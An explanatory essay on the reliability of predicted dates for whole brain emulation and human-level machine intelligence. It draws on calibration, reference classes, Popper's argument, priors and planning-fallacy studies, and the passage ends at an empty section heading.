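# How far to trust predicted dates for brain emulation and human-level machine intelligence

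## What a predicted date claims

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to measure a particular brain and use the measurements to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would, through the same internal processes. Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do the intellectual work a human can, regardless of how it works internally. People have predicted dates for thinking machines since at least 1950, when Alan Turing gave an estimate for the year 2000. Predicted dates for brain emulation came later.

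Some forecasters name a year, while others decline to. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project in Lausanne, said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years" (quoted in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*). When an interviewer asked the neuroscientist Randal Koene for timelines in December 2011, he listed some milestones for the following year but gave no date for a finished emulation, according to *SIM Video Podcast Interview with Dr. Randal A. Koene*, a summary on his foundation's site. He said the time needed depends on the effort people put in.

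These two answers don't really conflict, because Markram gave a deadline and Koene described what a deadline would depend on. They were also talking about different machines. Koene pointed out in that interview that projects like Markram's use statistical data about brains in general, while an emulation needs data from one subject.

### Emulation, simulation and human-level intelligence

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run another machine's software by reproducing that other machine's low-level workings. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applied the word to brains. In the report, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation also reproduces the chain of causes inside it.

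In Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, a system has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state and gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F and f are the same rule once one relabels the states. Taken literally, this would rule out brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and then tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done, given the same noise.

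Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and illustrate it with a diary, which holds far too little information to specify the brain of the person who wrote it. A language model trained on the diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one.

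In neuroscience, a brain simulation is usually a model of a brain or brain region that researchers build from general or statistical data, and it need not behave like any individual. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 model from Fudan University with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, which ran at 1/120 of real speed for about five minutes of biological time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and cut the number of synapses per neuron to about 600, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. Anyone who had predicted "a human brain on a computer by 2025" could count that model as a success, even though it falls far short of the definition of an emulation.

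Emulating a brain takes three kinds of work. Researchers have to record activity in a living brain, with electrodes or with microscopes that show neurons lighting up as they fire. They have to map the wiring by slicing a dead brain very thinly, imaging the slices and tracing every neuron through them. The resulting map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them is called a connectome. Researchers also have to build a model that runs, a large set of equations whose adjustable numbers come from the recordings and the wiring map. Mapping is further along than recording: complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. For the worm, which has about 300 neurons, the most recorded at once is roughly half.

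The worm also shows why one kind of data can't replace another. Neither worm researchers nor Blue Brain could emulate anything, because each had only part of the data they needed. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung observed that Blue Brain had elaborate models of neurons but no connectome showing how to connect them, while worm researchers had the connectome but lacked good models of the neurons.

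Human-level machine intelligence is a separate event from brain emulation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, list scanning a brain and running the scan as one way to reach it, but engineers may get there without copying a brain. Schons notes that language models already reproduce a good deal of human behaviour with an architecture unlike the brain's, just as aircraft fly without flapping. A working human emulation that ran at a useful speed would itself be a human-level machine intelligence, so someone who gives such an emulation a 30% chance by some year has to give human-level machine intelligence at least 30% by that year. The probability they give human-level machine intelligence doesn't set a minimum for emulation, because it could arrive by another route.

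Surveys and forecasts define "human-level" differently. Armstrong and Sotala mean "human-comparable cognitive performance". A 1973 survey by Donald Michie asked about computers "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", as quoted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ray Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 concerns the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. A machine might meet one of these standards years before another, so comparing two dates requires checking the wording behind each.

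### Dating something nobody has built

Someone predicting a date for human brain emulation has no earlier one to look at, and it is unclear what work is required or how anyone would judge that it was finished. This makes the prediction different from a contractor's date for a bridge, which can draw on other bridges, a list of jobs, and the knowledge that an inspector will decide when the bridge is finished.

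A predicted date for brain emulation depends on which components a model must have, and that list is unsettled. The 2008 report is subtitled "A Roadmap", but Koene, who had been at the workshop, later said that those involved pretty much agreed it wasn't one. He told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, that the report dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and left out how to work out what an unknown piece of tissue does from the signals going in and coming out. Schons writes that there is "no official list" of required components. His own list includes a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells, hormones and similar influences, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use, and he says that no existing model has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat the requirements as unresolved. Schons raises the possibility that a faithful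 model needs hundreds of molecular labels per neuron, in which case any date based on a handful would have to change.

The test of success is just as loosely defined. Seung called the lack of a well-defined criterion a "potentially fatal flaw" of Blue Brain. He argued that a Turing-style comparison with the original becomes useful only when the model is close to success, and can't show whether a half-built model is on the right track. More than a decade later, Zanichelli and colleagues still find no standardized evaluation criteria. They propose some, including a rule that a model counts as "whole brain" if it has at least 90% of the neurons, but add that meeting their minimum for an emulation doesn't show that the emulation is accurate.

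In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation appeared to have a well-defined goal, whereas they saw no clear measure of how far artificial intelligence still had to go. In 2011, Koene called the work on emulation concrete and plannable. They seem right about mapping, because one can count the neurons traced so far and estimate what the rest will take. Progress from that data to an emulated brain that produces behavior is harder to measure this way. The worm C. elegans has had a published connectome since 1986, but there is still no working emulation of it.

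### Five kinds of statement with a year in them

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as something that constrains our expectation of the future. Statements that contain a year do this to very different degrees. The invented examples below all concern the first emulation of a mouse brain.

| Kind | Invented example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Point date | "It will happen in 2041." | 2041 passes without it, or it happens earlier. |
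| Median date with a range | "I give it 10% by 2034, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080." | No single outcome. A long record of similar forecasts can discredit the forecaster. |
| Conditional forecast | "If someone commits $1 billion by 2030, it will happen by 2042." | The money arrives and the emulation doesn't. Without the money, the claim goes untested. |
| Target | "Our laboratory will deliver it by the end of 2040." | The laboratory can miss it, but a miss refutes a forecast only if the team also expected to succeed. |
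| "Not before" | "Nobody will do it before 2035." | Someone does it in 2034 or earlier. |

A target is the kind of date most easily mistaken for another kind. A team may set a date it thinks it has a one-in-five chance of meeting, because a tight date attracts money or keeps people working. This need not be dishonest, but a listener who takes the date for the team's median estimate is mistaken. A "not before" date is often the safest thing an expert can say, and it excludes very little. The mouse example would remain true if the emulation came in 2036, in 2300 or never.

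Actual predictions tend to combine different kinds of claim. In 2014 Muehlhauser asked Koene when scientists would emulate a fruit fly's brain, by whatever definition of success he chose. Koene said that if the mapping of brain activity advanced as much in the next five years as connectomics had in the last five, someone might be able to propose a project in five to seven years. The project would take eight to ten years, so he put the earliest date for a first emulation about 15 to 17 years away. (The low ends of his ranges add up to 13.) His answer gives an earliest date, roughly 2029 to 2031, that depends on progress in mapping brain activity. "Fly brain by 2030" would look like a fair summary but would omit both the condition and the fact that the date was the earliest he expected.

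A fly-brain model that a Berkeley group published in 2024 may already have proved Koene wrong. It has the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons in the fly's brain, and it reproduced feeding and grooming responses. Schons considers it far from a complete virtual fly, since the researchers silenced most of the brain and the model neither flies nor learns. But Koene had spoken only of a "first, draft version", so one could argue it either way. More data about the model wouldn't settle the question, because it is unclear what he meant by success.

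Schons predicts the first human brain emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls the budget and timeline optimistic and makes both conditional on success with a brain of under a million neurons. He also says the emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it as late as the end of the century. He expects the first emulations to be generic, combining data from many brains. Under the definition of whole brain emulation used above, making a generic emulation is different from copying one person, and easier.

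### Calibration

A single outcome cannot refute a probability other than 0% or 100%, so judging a forecaster who gives probabilities requires a record of many forecasts. Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster has made twenty forecasts, each at 80%. If she is well calibrated, about sixteen should come true, and anything from fourteen to eighteen would be unremarkable. If only eight did, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because if the events were independent and 80% was right, a result that bad would occur in about one in ten thousand such sets. Her next 80% is better read as something closer to 40%. Similarly, if she gives 10%-to-90% ranges for ten events, about eight should fall inside their ranges.

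The first human brain emulation will happen once or never, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it. A single outcome still gives a little information. If Ann gave it an 80% chance by 2050 and Bob gave it 20%, and it happens in 2048, the odds favouring Ann's view over Bob's rise by a factor of four. That is about as much evidence as one correct prediction would give in many other fields, and most people would want more before making an important decision. A forecaster can build a track record on nearer events, such as whether a given laboratory finishes a given connectome on time, but using that record to judge their predictions about emulation assumes that the skill carries over.

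### Reference classes, and the inside and outside views

A forecaster who has no record of the event itself can look at past cases they consider comparable. Those cases are called a reference class, and forecasting from how they turned out is called the outside view. Armstrong and Sotala describe it as gathering specific examples and claiming that they all follow the same underlying trend. They give the example of Kurzweil, who noticed that transistor counts, disk sizes and network capacity had all grown exponentially, put artificial intelligence in the same category, and concluded that it would develop exponentially too.

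The result of that argument depends nearly entirely on the choice of category. For example, two forecasters might assess a team's ten-year plan for a human emulation, using invented numbers here. One compares it with large laboratory projects that had a budget and a schedule, finds that the typical one took 50% longer than planned, and predicts fifteen years. The other compares it with technologies that were described in detail before anyone built them, finds that a fifth of them arrived within fifty years, and predicts that it will probably not happen in the lifetime of anyone on the team. Both have taken the outside view. Human emulation has no precedent, which in practice means that it resembles members of both classes without clearly belonging to either.

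A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case: the steps, how long each should take, and what has to come first. Koene's arithmetic about the fly is an example. This approach uses knowledge that no table of past projects contains, but it includes only the steps the forecaster knows about, so a missing step makes the date too early.

A detailed estimate can also be too pessimistic. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the connectome of a mouse would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreaders alone. Three years later Schons estimated about five years and $100 million (elsewhere in the same essay, the low hundreds of millions), citing a way to swell brain tissue so that ordinary microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and software that does most of the proofreading. A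 crude outside view that simply extended the trend in costs might have done better than the 2023 estimate, since the cost of reconstructing a neuron had already fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent small animals. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, and the newer figure is also a forecast.

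## Theoretical reasons to expect such dates to be wrong

The two estimates for the mouse differ so much because the later one relies on techniques that the earlier one didn't count on. The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought such surprises were unavoidable. He argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because new knowledge changes it and nobody can have that knowledge in advance. If his argument extends to single technologies, even a carefully worked-out date for the first human emulation is worthless. Most of the other theoretical arguments are weaker, in that they allow that a date could be right but give reasons why it probably won't be.

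### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Popper was arguing against Marx and others who claimed to have found laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's reasoning in five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and people who look for one are wasting their time. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, which Popper defended on the grounds that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who reasoned from population growth and finite resources that mass starvation was inevitable, but could not have known what people would later learn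 about producing food.

Alasdair MacIntyre applied the same thought to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle. The forecaster has then already thought of the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict. MacIntyre concluded that "the prediction of radical conceptual innovation is itself conceptually incoherent" (quoted in the Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress*).

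Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, nobody has any of it now, but the definition doesn't show how much of what people will know later is unknown now. The same article mentions, and sets aside, a simpler reply: early in the twentieth century some people predicted television without understanding how to make a set. This reply is more useful for thinking about dates, because it shows that people can have a clear idea of what a machine will do before they know how to build it. Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, could define a brain emulation in equations in 2008 although they couldn't make one. The Acton Institute article makes a similar point about predictions by Bill Gates, most of which combined existing concepts and so escaped MacIntyre's argument.

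So the wheel argument doesn't rule out predicting that someone will emulate a human brain. It doesn't obviously rule out predicting when, either, since predicting a date requires much less detail than describing the invention. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year without knowing what any of the inventions will be. MacIntyre seems to have allowed for this. *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's summary of his book, lists statistical regularities, including unexplained ones, among the things he thought make human life predictable.

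Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, shows how well extrapolating a trend can work. A chip of 1974 had about 6,000 transistors. Doubling that every two years gives a hundred million in about 2002, and processors for home computers passed that number in about 2003. Nobody in 1974 could have described the manufacturing methods of 2003, but the forecast worked because thousands of engineers contributed and their separate surprises averaged out. Popper's argument has more force where a date depends on a single breakthrough, because there is no such averaging.

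Popper conceded that his argument "does not refute the possibility of every kind of social prediction". He exempted forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions. McDonough gives the example of forecasting how a specified tax cut will affect growth over the next twelve months, but he would have little confidence in such a forecast over ten years, let alone fifty. By this standard, it looks safe to trust a forecast that a funded laboratory will finish a particular connectome within three years, but not a forecast of human emulation in the 2040s.

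Popper's argument is still a good objection to dates that rest on the inside view, because a forecaster can't list a step that needs an idea nobody has had. But an unforeseen idea can also remove steps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives examples of both errors. Experts who called flight impossible had overlooked a way to do it, and experts who promised flying cars had overlooked obstacles. The argument is therefore a reason to widen a range of dates at both ends, but not to move the whole range later.

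### Grind and insight

How much wider the range should be depends on whether emulation needs new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala call progress "grind" if it takes only hard work and money, and "insight" if it takes new and unexpected ideas.

Armstrong and Sotala think people are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Project managers often estimate well if they aren't directly involved in the project, and video game release dates tend to be optimistic but not absurd, even though making a game is partly creative work. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers that has been open since 1859. They at least know what they are trying to prove, whereas someone waiting for an insight into intelligence doesn't know what the insight will be about. Prediction would be easier if any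 one of several insights would be enough, but Armstrong and Sotala want good grounds before anyone assumes this.

Many forecasters have assumed, without arguing for it, that machine intelligence is grind, meaning work that takes effort but no new insights. They work out when computers will match the brain in operations per second and give that year as the date. Armstrong and Sotala accept such a forecast only if the forecaster has shown that no new insights are needed. They name Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for emulation as one of the few convincing cases.

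*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* doubts that emulating a brain cell by cell will work in practice. The argument for it, which the essay also sets out, is that cells do all of a brain's signal processing, so anyone who can emulate a cell can emulate a brain with proportionally more resources. The essay compares two programs. One is an enormous list of each neuron's properties and connections, and nobody needs to understand what the whole program computes. The other looks like unusually complicated machine-learning software, with learning algorithms that a person can read. The essay presents the second as more promising, but researchers would need insight into how the brain works before they could write it.

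Sandberg's later view treats less of brain emulation as grind, or steady work, than Armstrong and Sotala's reading of his roadmap does. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which simulates possible arrival dates, he calls scanning "basically engineering" and expects it to take about as long as the Human Genome Project did. But he calls turning the scan into a running model an open-ended problem, and doubts that anyone can estimate progress on it because "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful". Researchers will have done much of the work before they can tell which earlier problem it resembles. If interpreting a scan resembles calibrating an instrument, it might take a few years. If it resembles predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, it might take fifty, as that problem did.

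The failure to emulate the roundworm from its connectome may not be evidence for Sandberg's side, because the recordings of the worm's neurons are incomplete. The trouble could simply be missing measurements, which steady work could supply. It would be a better test if several well-funded teams had a complete set of recordings for a decade. If they still couldn't build the emulation, that would suggest that they lacked an idea.

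Schons thinks success needs both further breakthroughs and an effort to industrialize neuroscience, in a field where only a few hundred people work on the problem. If so, most of the uncertainty about the date comes from the breakthroughs. Suppose the industrial effort will take about ten years and the breakthroughs anywhere from five to sixty. If one must follow the other, the total is fifteen to seventy years, and a better estimate of the industrial effort would hardly narrow that range.

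### When expert judgement works

Even if a date is predictable in principle, experts may have had no chance to learn how to predict it. Armstrong and Sotala drew on work by James Shanteau (1992) and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) to list ten features of a task that help expert judgement, each with an opposite that harms it. The list applies to predicting the first human emulation roughly as follows.

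| Helps judgement | Harms judgement | Dating the first human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| The material stays the same | The material changes | Harms. A new imaging method can overturn a cost estimate within a few years. |
| The expert judges things | The expert judges behaviour | Mixed. Brain tissue is a thing, but funders and researchers set the pace. |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree | Harms. They have no settled list of what a model must contain. |
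| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable | Mixed. Scanning is fairly predictable, and interpreting scans isn't. |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | Helps. Hardly anyone expects such a date to be exact. |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Harms. There is only one first human emulation, though mapping small brains does repeat. |
| The expert gets feedback | The expert gets none | Harms. The date has to arrive before anyone can check it. |
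| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible | Mixed. One can count traced neurons, but no standard test measures a model's accuracy. |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem doesn't break into parts | Helps. Recording, mapping and modelling can each have an estimate. |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare | Harms. Few people have built a model that computes a date. |

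Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature that clearly helps in predicting dates for human-level machine intelligence, which is that people expect errors. Predictions about brain emulation have somewhat more in their favor, mainly because the problem can be broken into parts and some of the progress can be counted.

Feedback is probably the most important row. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning finds out by evening whether it rained, and after a year has 365 results to learn from. Someone who predicts the date of the first human emulation gets one result at most. The favourable rows can't make up for this. Even an expert who breaks the problem into parts and measures everything measurable can learn only from outcomes that her dates tend to be too early, and by how much.

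Armstrong and Sotala advise experts to give their task more of the features that help people predict well, for instance by training on related problems that give feedback. Emulation offers more of these problems than artificial intelligence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that emulation's milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, are clearer than the benchmarks for AI systems. A researcher could predict every January how many neurons the main laboratories will trace that year, and check the prediction in December.

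She would learn about mapping that way, but much less about interpretation. Simulation speed doesn't help with interpretation either, because it measures the computer's performance, and a fast model may still behave nothing like the brain. The clearest milestones are in the parts of the work that were already easiest to date.

Another remedy is to have experts write down their criteria and use a formula to turn these into a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala report that simple formulas often predict better than the experts who supplied the criteria. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examine five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's predictions and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI research, and also favour models over expert judgement. The evidence for formulas comes largely from medicine and psychology,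 where researchers could check both kinds of prediction against what happened to patients. For emulation, there are no outcomes to fit a formula to. Writing down a formula still exposes an expert's assumptions and keeps them consistent, but the predicted date will be wrong if an assumption is wrong.

### Several prerequisites

Breaking the problem into parts also makes it easy to predict too early a date. Suppose a forecaster decides that a human emulation needs four things: good enough recordings, a scan, a method for turning the data into a model, and a big enough computer. She gives each a median date of 2050 and a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15 years, so each has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2035 and 2065. If she then gives the emulation a median date of 2050 too, she overlooks that it can't arrive until the last of the four does.

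The median date for a whole brain emulation is later than the median date for each part it needs, because the emulation has to wait for whichever part comes last. Suppose it needs four parts, whose arrival dates are independent and normally distributed with a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years. The chance that all four have arrived by 2050 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%. The chance that all four have arrived reaches 50% when each part has about an 84% chance of having arrived, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. That happens one standard deviation after 2050, so the median date for the emulation is 2065. With ten such parts, it would be about 2072.

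All of this assumes that the four parts arrive independently. If their dates were perfectly correlated, so that an early scan always meant an equally early computer, the median would stay at 2050. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would be about 2061. The true correlation is surely above zero, since one large funder or AI could speed up every part at once. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) suggested that AI could bring emulation forward. If it sped up tracing, modelling and chip design together, those parts would all tend to come early, and if it disappointed, they would all tend to come late. Sandberg also expects better scanning and neuroscience to accelerate each other.

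Assuming independence also has a less obvious effect: it makes the forecaster look more certain. Each part alone has a 10%-to-90% range of 2031 to 2069, or 38 years. For the last of four independent parts, the range is 2052 to 2079, or 27 years. Her range has shrunk by more than a quarter, even though splitting the problem into parts taught her nothing new about any of them, and that should make her suspicious of the independence assumption.

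When any one of several routes would be enough, the same arithmetic gives an earlier date instead of a later one. Four independent routes to human-level machine intelligence, each with a median of 2050 and the same 15-year spread, would give a median of 2035 for the first to succeed. This is a reason not to apply the pessimism about emulation directly to machine intelligence in general. But if the routes all depend on the same missing insight, having four of them helps very little.

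A forecast can be calculated correctly and still give the wrong date because it omits a technology that emulation requires. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) describes emulation as the product of a complex network of technologies and argues that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. The rest may contain a bottleneck, a slow-moving technology that holds up everything else, and it may not be obvious which technology that is.

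As a small example, Sandberg's 2014 model counted only processing power, because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues now report that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain are memory capacity and the rate at which processors can exchange data. This doesn't strictly refute Sandberg, since storage and working memory aren't quite the same thing, but it shows how a date based on processing power alone could arrive before computers are good enough.

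But Alstott also argues that even noisy forecasts can identify bottlenecks. Suppose, for illustration, that three parts have medians of 2050 and a fourth has a median of 2090, all independent and with the 15-year spread used above. The fourth will then come last more than nine times in ten, so a forecaster can be decades out about every date and still identify the bottleneck. Alstott adds that this helps researchers too, because work on the bottleneck brings the final date forward, while work on another part may only mean that part is ready sooner and has to wait.

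### Putting a probability on ignorance

Someone who accepts these arguments may conclude that it is best to say nothing. The usual answer is that ignorance is itself a state one can describe with probabilities, and that there are rules for doing so. The oldest is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

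m / (n + m + 1).

The rule requires only the year in which people started trying, and no knowledge of brains. If the effort began in 1994, n is 32 and the chance of success in the twenty years from 2026 is 20/53, or about 38%. If it began in 2007, the year of the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap, n is 19 and the chance is 20/40, or 50%.

The 12-point gap between these two answers comes from a decision about what counts as trying, not from any difference in the neuroscience, and reasonable people could defend either year or several others. Oddly, the rule also gives a higher chance of success the less anyone has tried, because a later start means fewer recorded failures. If the effort began only in 2026, the chance of success by 2046 would be 20/21, or 95%, and the rule would give the same chance of building a perpetual motion machine within the first twenty years of trying. Calendar years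 are also a poor unit of effort for a field that has grown, because a year of work by hundreds of people should count for more than a year of work by a handful.

The source of the trouble is the assumption that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, which gives any project a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaces that 50% with a lower figure based on how other ambitious research goals have fared. ("Semi-informative" means that the method uses some general knowledge of this kind but no details of how the technology works.) If f is the chance of success in the first year, the formula becomes

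m / (n + m + 1/f − 1),

and setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's version again. Davidson was estimating dates for artificial general intelligence, and his preferred values of f ran from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. There is no guarantee that the same values suit emulation, but they show what happens to the numbers.

| First-year chance | Success by 2046 if effort began in 1994 | Success by 2046 if effort began in 2007 |
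|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 38% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 14% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

The start date now has almost no effect on the answer, but the choice of f can change it by a factor of about seven. Choosing f requires deciding which past research projects emulation resembles, and Sandberg raised the same difficulty about interpreting scans. The method therefore can't give a precise probability to someone who doesn't already know the reference class.

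Someone who gives human emulation by 2046 a starting probability of 14%, near the top of the range based on Davidson's values, needs evidence that multiplies the odds by more than fifty to become 90% confident. A working mouse emulation might be strong enough evidence, but a plausible plan that ends with a date almost certainly wouldn't be.

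## How well people inside a project judge its length

A plan that ends with a date is weak evidence partly because people tend to expect their own projects to finish sooner than similar projects have. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this tendency the planning fallacy. They noticed that scientists and writers kept underestimating how long their work would take, even after years of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explained some of this, but people often made the same mistake even when they were penalized for it.

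Kahneman and Tversky blamed underestimates on the inside view, in which planners predict from the details of their own project. Builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time can dismiss them all. But if ten mishaps are possible, each independent and 10% likely, the chance of at least one is 65%. Adding some slack seldom helps enough, because the planner starts from the original date and stays close to it. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually take.

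### Students predicting their own work

The main evidence they cited was a study of engineers' estimates for power station repairs. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea in five studies of university students. For the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well as it possibly could and as badly as it possibly could.

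| Prediction | Average | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. About half took longer than their own worst-case estimates, which should rarely happen.

The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted longer times generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Multiplying every best estimate by about 1.6 would have made the average right and kept the students in the same order. But finding the right multiplier requires a similar group that has already finished, and no such group exists for brain emulation.

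In the second study, 104 students predicted when they would finish tasks they had planned for the coming week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They expected the academic tasks to take 5.8 days, but those they finished took 10.7. On average they were 74% sure of finishing these on time, but 37% did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so the optimism probably wasn't just an attempt to look good. Students with an outside deadline usually met it, but they finished about two days early when they had expected to finish a week early. An enforced deadline may therefore be a better guide than the date the worker expects.

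Buehler and colleagues then had 78 students think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for finishing, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past experience of any kind. The students attributed their own late projects to causes that were more temporary and more specific to the project than those they gave for a friend's lateness. Explanations like these give a student no reason to expect the next project to be late.

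The fourth study tested ways to correct the bias, using 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial. One group recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished, which made almost no difference to their predictions. Another group also worked out what date their usual habits implied this time and described how they might come to finish then. These students predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, while students given no such instructions predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The exercise removed the bias from the average prediction but did not make individual predictions more accurate, since the average error, early or late, was just under two days in both of these groups.

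### Do outsiders predict better?

The only evidence that Armstrong and Sotala cite for trusting the estimates of managers "not directly involved in the project" is the paper by Buehler and colleagues. Its fifth study compared insiders with outsiders, though the outsiders were students, not project managers. Each of these 123 students read about one of the uninstructed students from the tutorial experiment, including that student's own prediction, and predicted when he or she would finish. The observers thought much more about obstacles and past delays than the students doing the work had, but on average they predicted 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too long. Their average error was 2.7 days, against 1.8 for the students doing the work, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The study therefore shows that outsiders were less optimistic but doesn't show that they were more accurate.

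Outsiders can also be more optimistic than insiders. In an experiment with teams building with Lego, students from another university predicted the total working time. They overlooked the time larger teams spend coordinating even more than the builders did, and four-person teams would have overrun the students' predictions by 140% on average.

*Backward planning*, a paper on whether it helps to plan in reverse from the finish, reports that later experiments have found the optimistic bias in many personal, academic and work tasks. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed the wider literature and found that underestimates were more common than overestimates in engineering and management studies, but not in psychology studies. They also criticize many studies for confusing the hours a task takes with its delivery date. A student can be right that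 an essay needs ten hours and still hand it in late because she started late. Similarly, a brain researcher could be right that a project needs ten years of work but wrong about when anyone will fund it.

The size of a task may also affect how well people predict its length. Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed*, describes a pattern in which people overestimate how long small tasks will take and underestimate large ones. This would suggest that predicted dates for human emulation are too early, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think the pattern is partly a statistical artefact. If researchers sort tasks by how long they took, the longest ones will include many that were delayed by bad luck, and the predictions for those will look too low even if people were unbiased overall.

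### The record of large projects

The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the forecasts and results of more than 16,000 large projects, from railways to software, in 136 countries. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 47.9% of them came in on budget or better, 8.5% were both on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. On average, solar power projects cost 1% more than planned, wind farms 13% more and nuclear power stations 120% more.

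Information technology (IT) projects in the database overran their budgets by 73% on average, mainly because of a minority with very large overruns. The 18% of projects that overran by at least half had an average overrun of 447%, which implies that the other 82% came in slightly under budget on average. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, gives a lower average for IT projects, about 30% over the estimate, but also mentions errors of 200% and more. A forecaster who only adds the average overrun to a plan will be too pessimistic about most projects and far too optimistic about a few.

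A project can go over budget and still finish on time. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), using figures from Flyvbjerg and Allison Stewart, reports that the Summer Olympics have gone over budget by 252% on average and the Winter Olympics by 135%. Yet the Games nearly always open on the promised day, because the organisers can spend more or deliver less but can't easily move the date. For example, Montreal held the 1976 Games in a stadium whose retractable roof was 13 years late.

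Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think lists of failed time predictions give an unfair impression, because people coordinate an enormous amount of work by predicting how long things take, and the failures are easier to remember. Their example of a success is the Great Pyramid of Giza, which the builders finished before the pharaoh died. They add that the planners probably drew on experience with earlier pyramids.

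### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

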